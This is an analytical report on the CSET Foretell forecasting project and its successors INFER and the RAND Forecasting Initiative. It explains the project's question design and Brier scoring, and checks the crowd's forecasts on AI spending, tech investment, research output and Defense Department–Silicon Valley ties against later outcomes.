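# CSET Foretell and INFER forecasts on AI and US–China technology competition

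## How the forecasting project worked and how to read its record

Foretell was a public website where volunteers predicted measurable events in technology and security, especially in US–China competition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, started it as a pilot in 2020. Volunteers estimated, for example, how much the Defense Department would spend on AI research, the dollar value of China's chip imports, and the likelihood of a violent conflict in the South China Sea. The site combined their answers into a crowd forecast intended for policymakers and their advisers. It became INFER in January 2022 and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) in 2024, and has since closed. A read-only archive of questions, crowd forecasts and outcomes remains.

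### Small questions for a large one

The project grew out of a tournament run from 2010 to 2014 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. IARPA wanted to find the best way to estimate the odds of geopolitical events. As Page (2021) recounts in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, a team led by the University of Pennsylvania professors Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won every year by pooling the judgments of a large and varied group. But policymakers made little regular use of the method.

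A forecast question must have an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute afterwards. "Will tensions between the United States and China rise?" is too vague, whereas "What will goods trade between the two countries be worth in 2021?" has a definite answer. But an official weighing a new export control learns little from one trade figure, which might fall because of a pandemic. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) quotes Tetlock, Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic on this trade-off: the precision that makes a question resolvable rules out the big questions.

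In a 2017 paper for IARPA, Tetlock proposed asking short-term questions in clusters. Each question would have a clear outcome, and together the answers could make one side of a large debate more plausible than the other. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, an article reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining this kind of probability judgment with scenario planning, in which analysts describe several plausible futures.

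CSET built a simplified version, and its *Introducing Foretell* (2020) defines the three layers. A scenario is a possible state of some part of the world three to seven years ahead, such as a new Cold War with China. A predictor is a trend that would signal movement towards that scenario, such as rising tensions. A metric is something countable over the next three to 18 months, such as the volume of trade. CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because no single metric captures it. It first applied the scheme to three scenarios for 2025, and later to the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley.

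Somebody has to decide that trade and visa numbers stand for "tensions", and accuracy scores can't test that decision. A crowd could predict every number correctly even if the numbers were a poor measure of tensions.

### From Georgetown to RAND

Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built and operated the platform throughout. Foretell became part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) in January 2022, according to CSET. Cultivate Labs ran INFER with the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). The Defense Department funds ARLIS, but the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded INFER, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). INFER was meant to give the US government early warning, and its public site was to be one of several, with others for people inside government.

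The project announced its new name, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, in February 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND, a policy research organisation, formally launched the initiative that September (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). Questions now came from RAND's researchers and the policymakers they supported, and covered a wider range of subjects. In 2024 these included Russian disinformation in Germany and security in Africa, as well as China's attempts to make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

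The closing date is less clear, but indirect evidence points to 2026. On the archive's front page, the RAND Forecasting Initiative states that the programme has concluded, without giving a date or a reason, and RAND does not appear to have published either elsewhere. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still described the initiative as aiming to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview with the researcher Lennart Heim, gives December 2025 as the end of his RAND post but describes him as a current member of the platform's group of top forecasters. The archive also lists seven seasons, the periods over which the site ranked its users. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's table of season dates shows five up to the end of 2024, and its *RFI's Best Forecasters of 2024* (2025) announced the start of a sixth. A seventh would fall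 in 2026 if seasons kept to the calendar year.

### Who forecast

Page and colleagues reported about 1,000 registered forecasters in October 2020, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. By December 2021, Page reported nearly 2,000, with professionals now prominent alongside the students. Applicants needed no particular expertise.

The number of registered users overstates how many people contributed to any one forecast. An average question drew about 60 forecasters. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) counted a little over 500 people with an accuracy score in November 2020. The season leaderboards ranked 152 people for the first season, 450 for 2022 and 167 for 2024.

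From 2021 the project also had a group of "pro" forecasters, whom Page describes as the 50 most accurate of the previous year. Under RAND, the pros earned a monthly stipend and worked on assigned topics. RAND reported that they consistently beat the wider crowd during 2024.

### Questions, crowd forecasts and resolution

Forecasters answered each yes/no question with a single probability. In October 2020, for instance, the crowd gave a 17 percent chance of violent conflict in the South China Sea during the first half of 2021 (Page and Barker 2020, *Forecasting Conflict in the South China Sea*).

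Metric questions were about the future value of a data series and usually divided the possible values into bands. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) had five bands, from under $200 million to over $500 million, and each forecaster divided 100 percent probability among them. In August 2021 CSET added rolling questions, which followed one series through several successive periods. These could have more bands. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of highly cited U.S. AI publications* (2021), for example, had ten.

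The crowd forecast began as the unweighted average of everyone's forecasts. In its 2022 rules, INFER promised to move later to better methods, such as giving more weight to people with good track records. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) repeated the promise in the same words. The archive refers only to a "primary aggregation method", so readers cannot tell from it which formula produced a given percentage.

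A mean forecast also becomes outdated if people do not update their answers. The Defense Department question drew 109 forecasts from 83 people, so at least 57 of them never revised their first answer. People forecast more often on other questions. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2021), on semiconductor chips, drew 620 forecasts from 70 people.

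Each question's background text named the data source and the rule for reading it. The chip question, for example, used the United Nations' Comtrade database and counted everything under customs code 8542. After the data came out, an administrator resolved the question, and the platform's team had sole discretion over the answer. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021), about chipmaking equipment sold to China, needed a clarification two months after it opened. Comtrade's export figure already includes re-exports, so adding them separately would count them twice. The team had voided an earlier version because of a data error.

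### The Brier score

The platform measured accuracy with the Brier score, a method borrowed from weather forecasting. For a question with several possible answers, take the probability on each answer, subtract 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it did not, square the result and add up the squares:

BS = Σ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Here fₖ is the probability assigned to answer k, and oₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. A perfect forecast scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores 2. Suppose a hypothetical question has answer bands from A (lowest) to E (highest), and the correct answer is D.

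| Band | Forecast | Squared error | Squared error with 20% on every band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| B | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| C | 20% | 0.0400 | 0.04 |
| D (true) | 40% | 0.3600 | 0.64 |
| E | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | 0.475 | 0.80 |

The forecast clearly beats an even spread, even though it gave the true band less than a 50 percent chance. If C had come true instead, the same forecast would have scored 0.875, which is worse than the even spread. Both put 20 percent on C, but the forecast's large share on D would have added to its penalty.

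The benchmark for judging a score depends on the number of possible answers. A forecast that spreads probability evenly scores 0.5 on a yes/no question, 0.8 with five bands and 0.9 with ten, so raw scores from different formats are not comparable. Some writers score yes/no questions using only the "yes" probability. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, notes that the two versions differ by a factor of two.

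The plain formula ignores the order of the bands. If spending lands in D, probability placed on neighbouring C is penalised as much as the same probability placed on distant A, other things being equal. The IARPA tournament had a variant for ordered answers, and swiftsam (2014) published code for it as *ordinal brier scoring*. The variant splits the bands at every boundary (A against the rest, A and B against the rest, and so on) and scores each split as a yes/no question. The invented forecast would score 0.105 averaged over the four splits, and the even spread would score 0.30. It is uncertain whether Foretell and its successors used this variant. Their published rules mention only the Brier score, and an account of Cultivate Labs' scoring from 2020 gives the plain formula. Scores calculated from the archive's percentages may therefore differ from those the site computed.

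That account comes from *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (2020) by Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, who ran tournaments on the company's software. The paper also describes the software's "Accuracy Score", which the platform's rules later called Net Brier Points and then the relative Brier score. For each day on which a person has a live forecast, the software subtracts the median Brier score of everyone forecasting that day from the person's own. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. A negative result means the person did better than the median overall. Someone who scores 0.475 against a median of 0.60 throughout a 100-day question ends with −0.125. Someone who makes the same forecast for only the last 50 days, against the same median, gets half that, −0.0625.

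The division rewards people who are right early. Schuler and colleagues objected that it also punishes people who are wrong early more than people who are wrong late, even though the latecomers had more information. The larger limit for policy readers is that the leaderboards compare forecasters with one another. A poor forecast can earn a strongly negative score if the rest of the crowd did worse, so judging the crowd requires going back to the probabilities and the outcomes.

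### What the archive holds

The archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 were scored. It keeps the leaderboards and a page for each scored question, usually with a chart of the daily crowd forecast, but does not show individual forecasts. Forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales, short explanations of their reasoning, but the archive does not list these among its preserved material, so readers usually cannot tell why the crowd forecast changed.

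The "final crowd forecast", the most prominent figure on each page, needs to be read with care because it is the last forecast computed before the question closed, and many questions closed after much of the forecast period had passed. The question on Defense Department contracts covered July to December 2020 and closed on 7 December, 160 days into the 184-day period. In *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* (March 2021), CSET warned that some forecasters might have used data from the period they were predicting, and promised to close questions before that period began. It had also compared earlier forecasts on the questions most at risk and found no material difference. But the question on China's chip imports in 2022, which opened in April 2021, stayed open until 2022 was over.

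When the archive has a chart for a question, the crowd's forecast on the day the period began is the better test of foresight. The archive has no chart for the contracts question, only the closing percentages, which are weaker evidence of foresight than the same percentages would have been in June.

The record is also harder to interpret because questions are missing. Of the 409 published, 298 were scored, and the other 111, more than a quarter, are not in the question archive. Some were voided and others may never have resolved, but the front page does not give separate counts. The losses are probably not random, because a question can be scored only if its data source survives. Several of the AI measures depended on a private company's labels or on a classifier that CSET had built, which are easier to lose or revise than customs statistics. The scored questions may therefore lean towards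 things that governments already counted.

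## Forecasts of AI spending, investment and research output, checked against the data

### From scenarios to a measure of surprise

CSET first tried its layered scheme on what US technology and security policy might face in 2025. In *Future Indices*, Page and colleagues considered the four combinations of rising or falling US–China tensions with a booming or declining US AI industry. They dropped the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry, which they judged unlikely after consulting experts.

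Three scenarios remained. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while AI booms, economic and security goals keep conflicting, and the Defense Department and the AI industry become deeply divided. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and AI flourishes with the help of remote, global workforces. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy worsens and the AI industry relies more on defense funding.

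Foretell asked the crowd only about metrics, not about the scenarios themselves. Page and colleagues then compared each crowd forecast with a projection from the metric's own history. They made the projections by exponential smoothing, a formula that extends a series' trend and seasonal pattern and gives recent data the most weight. The gap between a value and its projection, scaled by how uncertain the projection is, is the trend departure:

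T = (V − P) / W

Here V is either the crowd's forecast or the actual figure, P is the projection, and W is the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval. For US–China goods trade in 2020, CSET projected $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion.

- Crowd: (510 − 635) / 151 = −0.83
- Actual: (560 − 635) / 151 = −0.50

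The crowd's error was 0.33, the difference between these two numbers, and the projection's error was 0.50, the size of the actual departure. The crowd did better, although it expected too steep a fall. But trade in 2019 had also been about $560 billion, and repeating that figure would have beaten both forecasts. CSET did not test the crowd against a no-change forecast.

Dividing by W, the width of the interval, puts trade, visas and research papers on one scale. It also means that a gap of the same size produces a smaller departure after an erratic year. Trade in 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, and the interval was $71 billion wide, so the departure was 1.5. That shortfall widened later intervals, so when the crowd forecast trade $142 billion below its projection for 2021, the departure was only 0.9.

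Page and colleagues averaged the crowd's departures within each predictor:

| Predictor | Crowd's departure on each metric | Average | Scenarios favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US–China tensions | Falling trade 0.9; fewer "extraordinary ability" visas for Chinese nationals 1.1; unfavourable US views of China 0.5; Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace 0 | 0.6 | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Balance |
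| Rising Defense Department AI research | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 | Domestic & Securitized; Tense Balance |
| Rising commercial AI research | Big tech revenue 0.3; private tech fundraising 0.3; machine learning jobs 0 | 0.2 | Virtually Integrated; Tense Balance |
| Rising skilled migration | Big tech's H-1B work visas −0.3 | −0.3 | Domestic & Securitized (because negative) |
| Growing remote tech economy | Remote software jobs 5.2 | 5.2 | Virtually Integrated |

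Page and colleagues read these numbers as a close contest between the two high-tension scenarios, with the commercial figures leaning slightly towards Tense Economic-Security Balance. That reading depends on excluding remote work. If each predictor counts equally for or against a scenario, Virtually Integrated comes first with an average of 0.9, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.9. Without remote work, the averages are 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance, 0.2 for Domestic & Securitized and −0.2 for Virtually Integrated, which matches the published reading. Page and colleagues declined to calculate scenario totals because a second round of averaging would magnify errors in the choice and weighting of metrics, and the effect of including remote work supports their concern.

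The scenario Tense Economic-Security Balance looks closest to what happened. Hu and Nishant (2025) reported for Reuters that US startup funding rose 75.6 percent in the first half of 2025, to $162.8 billion, largely because of AI. Big technology companies' capital spending grew from about $80 billion in 2019 to about $700 billion in 2026, according to an analyst quoted by S&P Global. Tensions rose too, and in spring 2025 Washington and Beijing briefly raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. The crowd's forecasts leaned only slightly in the right direction and did not point to an investment boom on this scale. Nobody scored the scenarios themselves. Page and colleagues had set no rule for deciding which one had come true, and it would be hard to judge whether a phrase like "deep divisions" applied.

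### Sixteen forecasts against the trend line

By March 2021, sixteen of the metrics had resolved. CSET's study of the results has two versions with different numbers. In the version on the forecasting platform, which includes the full table, CSET put the crowd's mean error at 0.28 and the projection's at 0.54. The crowd came closer on nine metrics and the projection on two. CSET called the other five ties because the errors differed by less than 0.1.

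Nine of the sixteen rows concern AI or technology investment:

| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's departure | Projection error | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Defense Department AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Computer vision papers (share) | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Machine learning jobs | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
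| AI publications per job posting | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 (printed as 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Private tech company funding | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Startup funding | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Facial recognition funding | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The 0.5 in the publications-per-posting row appears to be a misprint for 0.9. The projection's error is by definition how far the actual value departed from it, which was 0.9, and the published mean of 0.54 can be reproduced only with that figure.

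CSET hoped that the method would warn policymakers when a trend was about to break. It treated anything under 0.3 as no departure from trend, a cut-off it called arbitrary. Twelve metrics moved further than that, and the crowd predicted a departure of at least 0.3 in the right direction for eight of them. It raised no false alarms on the four metrics that stayed on trend. That is a good record for a warning system, but the crowd missed breaks in Defense Department AI grants, private tech funding, facial recognition funding and negative news coverage of facial recognition. Three of these four metrics measure funding. CSET noted that forecasters expected facial recognition funding and controversy to stay on trend, but both fell.

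Part of the crowd's overall lead comes from the pandemic. The projection's largest error, 1.6, was on the share of software engineering jobs open to remote work, because a formula based on earlier years could not anticipate the pandemic's effect. Without that row, the lead narrows, with mean errors of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.47 for the projection. Also excluding the projection's next largest error, on the share of O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, brings the means to 0.24 and 0.40. On the nine AI and investment rows alone, the lead is smaller still, at 0.23 against 0.32, and those rows include the only two where the projection beat the crowd.

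The projection was also a weak benchmark that year. If the published interval sizes are full widths, an outcome falls outside the 95 percent interval when its departure exceeds 0.5 in either direction. On that reading, at least five of the sixteen outcomes fell outside their intervals, when fewer than one would be expected to.

CSET urged caution because the sample was small, the forecast periods differed in length and some questions had stayed open into the period they covered. It called the crowd's mean error "significantly lower" without reporting a statistical test. In a simple test that treats each metric that was not a tie as a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as nine to two would occur about 7 percent of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the result because it assumes the metrics were independent, and the pandemic moved several of them together.

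The version on CSET's own website is less favourable to the crowd. It gives mean errors of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (0.55 further down the same page), with eight wins for the crowd and three for the projection. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23 percent of the time. CSET also listed defense AI spending among the crowd's biggest misses, saying that forecasters had expected contracts and grants to be well above the projection but both came in below it. In the platform's table, however, contracts are above the projection and the crowd's forecast for them is listed as a success.

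### Defense contracts and grants

The most likely explanation is a correction to the question on AI research contracts in the second half of 2020. Foretell took the answer from Bloomberg Government, a commercial service that sorts federal contracts into markets. A contract counted if it was in the service's AI and machine learning market and had a research and development code.

The platform first scored the question using an answer of $302.8 million. That figure appears in *csetforetell questions*, a saved copy of questions that were open in early 2021, which also gives the crowd's mean forecast of $441 million and describes the question as the crowd's biggest miss to date. The team then learned that federal procurement records could take up to 90 days to reach Bloomberg Government. It re-scored the question using an answer of $413 million, according to the archived page of the RAND Forecasting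 Initiative.

The new answer moved the outcome from a band the crowd had given a 22 percent chance to the $400–500 million band, which it had given 35 percent. The crowd's score under the plain Brier formula improved from 0.85, slightly worse than an even spread over the five bands would have scored, to 0.59. The first answer would also have misled an official following the series, because it implied that spending had fallen 38 percent from $490.5 million in the first half of 2020, while the corrected answer implied a fall of 16 percent.

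CSET does not say in either version that this correction accounts for the different results, but the numbers are mostly consistent with that explanation. The rounded figures in the platform's table imply a projection of roughly $340–365 million, so $302.8 million is below it and $413 million above. With the lower answer, the crowd's error on contracts would have been between about 0.7 and 1.0 instead of 0.2. That would turn one crowd win into a projection win, exactly the change between the two versions, and add 0.04 or 0.05 to the crowd's mean error, compared with a difference of 0.06 between the published means. Late data on contracts can't explain everything, however. On its own website CSET said that the crowd had also expected grants to be well above the projection, but in the platform's table the crowd's grants forecast matches the projection. CSET may have revised the grants data too.

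Foretell repeated the contracts question for the second half of 2021, opening it in January 2021. For a time, the background text gave the previous answer as $302.8 million, so some forecasters started from a figure that was too low by more than a quarter. The team fixed the timing problem by promising to wait for data available on 1 April 2022. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the team then lost access to Bloomberg Government's data, and an administrator voided the question. One of the two metrics for military AI research in the 2025 scenarios therefore produced only one scored result.

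The results for grants, the other metric, were similar. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020) counted grants whose abstracts in Dimensions, a research database, mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The crowd's mean forecast was $94.6 million, more than double the actual figure of $41.3 million. Yet the study of sixteen metrics records an error of only 0.3 and a tie with the projection. That implies a confidence interval roughly $150–210 million wide, several times what the department actually spent. A series this noisy will rarely register a surprise, so it is a poor warning signal regardless of who is forecasting.

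The $41.3 million may have been too low. An administrator voided the follow-up question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021), because "back-filled data" had undermined it. Records were still arriving for periods that had already ended. If the 2020 data was also missing late records, the crowd's error was smaller than it appears.

### Investment and research papers

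More of the questions about private investment and published papers survived, and the crowd forecast them poorly. The table below adds the contracts question for comparison. The scores use the plain Brier formula and the crowd's closing percentages. A forecast spread evenly across the answer options would score 0.80 on every row.

| Question | Crowd's favourite band | Band that came true | Crowd's probability on it | Brier score |
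|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense AI contracts, second half of 2020 | $400–500 million (35%) | $400–500 million | 35% | 0.59 |
| Private tech funding, second half of 2020 | $60–80 billion (37%) | $40–60 billion | 21% | 0.84 |
| Facial recognition funding, second half of 2020 | Over $1.1 billion (30%) | Under $200 million | 6% | 1.11 |
| US AI papers with a Chinese co-author, 2021 | 17–19% (44%) | 15–17% | 21% | 0.89 |
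| AI papers on arXiv, second half of 2021 | 30,000–32,000 (34%) | Under 26,000 | 1% | 1.26 |
| Private tech funding, second half of 2021 | $60–80 billion (46%) | Over $100 billion | 6% | 1.19 |
| Startup funding, second half of 2021 | $17–21 billion (46%) | Over $25 billion | 9% | 1.16 |

Six of the seven forecasts scored worse than an even spread of probability across the possible answers. Using the variant of the Brier score that gives credit for near misses changes this only for the startup question, which then barely beats an even spread. Seven questions are a small sample, and the last two rows largely reflect the same boom. Still, the three questions from 2020 in this table were also among the sixteen in CSET's study, so the crowd made some poor probability forecasts there despite its good average.

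The crowd overestimated private tech funding in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2020), with a mean forecast of $73.7 billion against the $59.0 billion that companies raised. The background text eventually included the $30.2 billion raised from July to September, and doubling that gives about $60 billion. Forecasters may have extrapolated from September, the strongest month, which would give $72.5 billion. Or they may never have returned to the question, since 65 people made only 75 forecasts. The crowd also overestimated in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much new funding will facial recognition companies raise* (2020), where it thought the highest band was most likely but funding fell in the lowest.

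A year later, the crowd underestimated funding instead. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will private U.S. tech companies raise* (2021) closed on 1 July 2021, before the forecast period began, so forecasters had no data from that period. They gave a 6 percent chance to a total above $100 billion, the top band. They gave 9 percent to the top band in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much funding will U.S. tech startups raise* (2021), which closed on the same day. Both totals fell in the top band. Investment in US startups nearly doubled that year to $330 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2022), the venture capital industry's quarterly review.

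The method was meant to detect surprises, but its answer bands made it hard for forecasters to express a boom. The crowd's published means for 2020 match a probability-weighted average of the bands' midpoints, with open-ended bands treated as being as wide as the others. For private tech funding, this calculation gives $73.6 billion, and the published mean is $73.7 billion. If CSET calculated the means this way, the mean for private tech funding could not have exceeded $110 billion, even if every forecaster had expected $200 billion.

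Something similar may have happened with research papers. The crowd forecast that 10,793 AI papers would be posted to the preprint server arXiv from July to September 2020, and the count was 10,808. For the second half of 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021) offered five bands. The crowd gave a 1 percent chance to the lowest, "less than 26,000", which proved correct. Six months at the 2020 pace would have produced about 21,600 papers, and even 20 percent growth on that would have stayed within the lowest band. The other four bands required faster growth, and forecasters may have taken the range as a hint about what to expect. Or they may have extrapolated from years in which the field had grown faster.

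Collaboration between the two countries' researchers was also lower than the crowd expected. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), the median forecast for 2021 was 18.4 percent, and the answer fell between 15 and 17 percent. The platform published that answer on 3 January 2022, while the next year's question was still open. When that question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2021), closed in April 2022, the crowd still gave a 54 percent chance that the 2022 figure would be above 18 percent, probably in part because some old forecasts had not been updated. In a saved copy of the page, this second question is closed but not yet resolved.

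The one near-perfect forecast in this group shows little foresight. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *On 30 June 2022, how much funding* (2022), forecasters predicted the total funding that Crunchbase, a company database, would show for AI companies founded in the previous year. The total had been $224.1 million in January. The crowd's final forecast gave a 97 percent probability to "more than 300 million", which was correct, but the question closed on the day it resolved, and anyone could check the running total on Crunchbase's website beforehand. The archive's daily chart starts in February, and its early months are a better guide to the crowd's foresight.

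## What defense and technology experts wanted tracked

CSET's first issue campaign, in 2021, provides the most direct evidence of which indicators people in policy wanted. CSET asked defense and technology specialists whether the Defense Department's relationship with Silicon Valley would improve over the next five years, and what they would watch to find out. The department had opened its Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to speed up its use of commercial technology. In 2018 Google employees protested the company's military work, and headlines described a culture clash.

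The survey loosely defined the relationship as the flow of information, technology and talent between the department and US tech companies that do not depend on defense contracts, and it counted more exchange as improvement.

### From interviews to 19 metrics

CSET wanted informed people who disagreed with one another, as they might in a real policy debate. According to Page, CSET drew up a first list itself, then used Elicit, a research assistant built on the language model GPT-3, to find similar people.

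CSET asked its interviewees what would make the relationship between the Defense Department and the technology industry better or worse. It drew two outcome measures from their answers, transactions (contracts between the department and the industry) and personnel (the department's access to the industry's talent). CSET also asked them to imagine that the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected and to give the most likely reasons, which became six factors. CSET then picked 19 metrics for the factors and outcome measures, and 17 stakeholders completed a survey.

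The percentages below show how many of the 17 thought that an increase in each factor would improve or worsen the relationship.

| Factor or outcome measure | Effect of an increase | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military aggression | 82% improve | China fires on a vessel in the South China Sea; seizes a Taiwanese-held feature there; attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan; Japanese air force responses to Chinese aircraft |
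| Chinese technology | 71% improve | Ratio of Chinese to US papers in AI's top 1%; share of chipmaker SMIC's revenue from chips of 28 nanometres or smaller |
| US tech sector strength | 24% improve, 29% worsen | Big tech revenue; funding of private tech companies; funding of tech startups |
| US political polarization | 65% worsen | Gap between voters' feelings about their own party and the other |
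| Distrust of military and government | 65% worsen | US acknowledges a lethal strike by an autonomous drone; low confidence in the military; concern about government use of data |
| Silicon Valley protests | 76% worsen | Employee protest at a big tech company over defense work |
| Transactions (outcome) | – | Big tech defense contracts; Northern California's share of research subcontracts; Defense Innovation Unit prototypes that lead to large purchases |
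| Personnel (outcome) | – | Share of top US AI papers with defense funding; share of Carnegie Mellon computer science graduates joining companies with defense contracts |

"Big tech" meant Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021), the article that opened the campaign to the crowd, had listed a seventh factor, general geopolitical threats. CSET dropped that factor's only metric, an index of geopolitical risk, after the index's methodology changed.

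China accounts for two of the six factors and six of the 19 metrics. Most stakeholders thought a more aggressive or more capable China would bring the department and the industry closer, so an improvement in their relationship could be a sign of a more dangerous world.

Stakeholders gave a probability for each yes/no metric. For most of the others, they chose one of five bands around a projection from past data. "On trend", for example, covered the 35th to 65th percentiles of the projected range. CSET averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands and converted the result into dollars or percentages, so the stakeholders' figures are less precise than they look. The crowd gave exact values for each year or half-year. By 4 November 2021, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

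### Using the crowd to arbitrate

Ten stakeholders expected the relationship to improve, five expected no change, and two expected it to get worse. Page compared the ten optimists with the other seven, here called the sceptics, to see which forecasts differed and which group the crowd agreed with.

Four of the ten optimists thought a stronger US tech sector would improve the relationship, and none of the sceptics did. A crowd forecast can help when people disagree about what will happen, such as how much big tech will earn, but it can't settle a disagreement about how that would affect the relationship.

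The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and each time the crowd was closer to the sceptics:

- **Low confidence in the military, 2024:** optimists 28 percent, sceptics 31 percent, crowd 31 percent.
- **Big tech's annual revenue, mid-2024:** optimists $2.6 trillion, sceptics $2.3 trillion, crowd $2.3 trillion.
- **Big tech's annual defense contracts, mid-2024:** optimists $1.9 billion, sceptics $1.4 billion ($1.3 billion in Page's summary table), crowd $1.4 billion.

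With only 17 people, some of these differences could easily be due to chance. If Page tested all 19 metrics at the usual 5 percent level, about one would appear significant even if the groups did not differ. The correlation between a stakeholder's forecast and overall expectation was about 0.5 in magnitude for both military confidence and revenue. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time in a group of 17, so these two results are weak evidence after so many comparisons.

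The correlation for contracts was 0.7, which would arise by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time. But this disagreement is the least informative, because the survey defined a better relationship as more exchange, so people who expected improvement would expect more contracts. In August, Page and Aiken had listed contracts as a metric with low disagreement, because only one of the five bands attracted more than a fifth of the stakeholders.

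The crowd thought an employee protest within a year was less likely than either the optimists or the sceptics did. It gave a 25 percent chance, while the stakeholders averaged 46 percent (optimists 38, sceptics 56). Individual stakeholders' estimates varied widely, from 8 to 95 percent. Most stakeholders thought protests would harm the relationship, so the crowd's lower forecast favoured the optimists' view.

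The crowd also expected more from China's technology than stakeholders did. Among the top 1 percent of AI papers in 2023, stakeholders forecast 0.98 Chinese papers for every US paper, and the crowd forecast 1.02, which would put China slightly ahead. For mid-2024, stakeholders expected SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to earn 16.4 percent of its revenue from its more advanced chips, and the crowd expected 19.9 percent.

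The crowd had an advantage as arbiter because it could use later information. It forecast that funding for private tech companies would reach $239 billion a year by mid-2024, while the stakeholders forecast $183 billion. Page thought that strong figures for the second quarter of 2021, which came out after the stakeholders had answered, had probably influenced the crowd.

### What happened

The target dates have passed, and five of the six metrics below can be checked. The outcomes for the three yes/no questions cover the same periods as the forecasts.

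| Metric | Stakeholders | Crowd, November 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in the military, 2024 | Optimists 28%, sceptics 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Big tech revenue, year to mid-2024 | Optimists $2.6 trillion, sceptics $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion | About $1.7 trillion |
| Big tech defense contracts, year to mid-2024 | Optimists $1.9 billion, sceptics $1.3–1.4 billion | $1.4 billion | No comparable figure |
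| China seizes a Taiwanese-held feature within six months | Optimists 13%, sceptics 21% | 8% | No |
| China attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan within six months | All 9% | 9% | No |
| US acknowledges a lethal strike by an autonomous drone within a year | Optimists 7%, sceptics 16% | 17% | No |

On both military confidence and revenue, the crowd sided with the group whose forecast was closer to the outcome. But both outcomes fell well outside the range between the two groups' forecasts, so an official who treated that range as the plausible limits would have been wrong both times. The forecasts of military confidence were three percentage points apart, and the closer one was seven points too low. The revenue forecasts were $0.3 trillion apart, and the closer one was about $0.6 trillion too high.

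The military figure comes from Gallup (2024), whose June poll found that 27 percent of Americans had "some" confidence in the military and 11 percent had "very little". CSET used a broad definition of low confidence that included both answers. The total was similar in Gallup (2026), at 37 percent, but a larger share of it was "very little".

The platform never scored these forecasts. The first version of the question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents who don't trust the U.S* (2021), used an irregular Pew Research Center survey, and the platform suspended it. The Gallup version, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the percentage of U.S. residents with "very little" or "some* (2021), closed on 29 January 2022, the month Foretell became INFER, and an administrator voided it. Gallup kept publishing the series, so missing data can't explain the decision.

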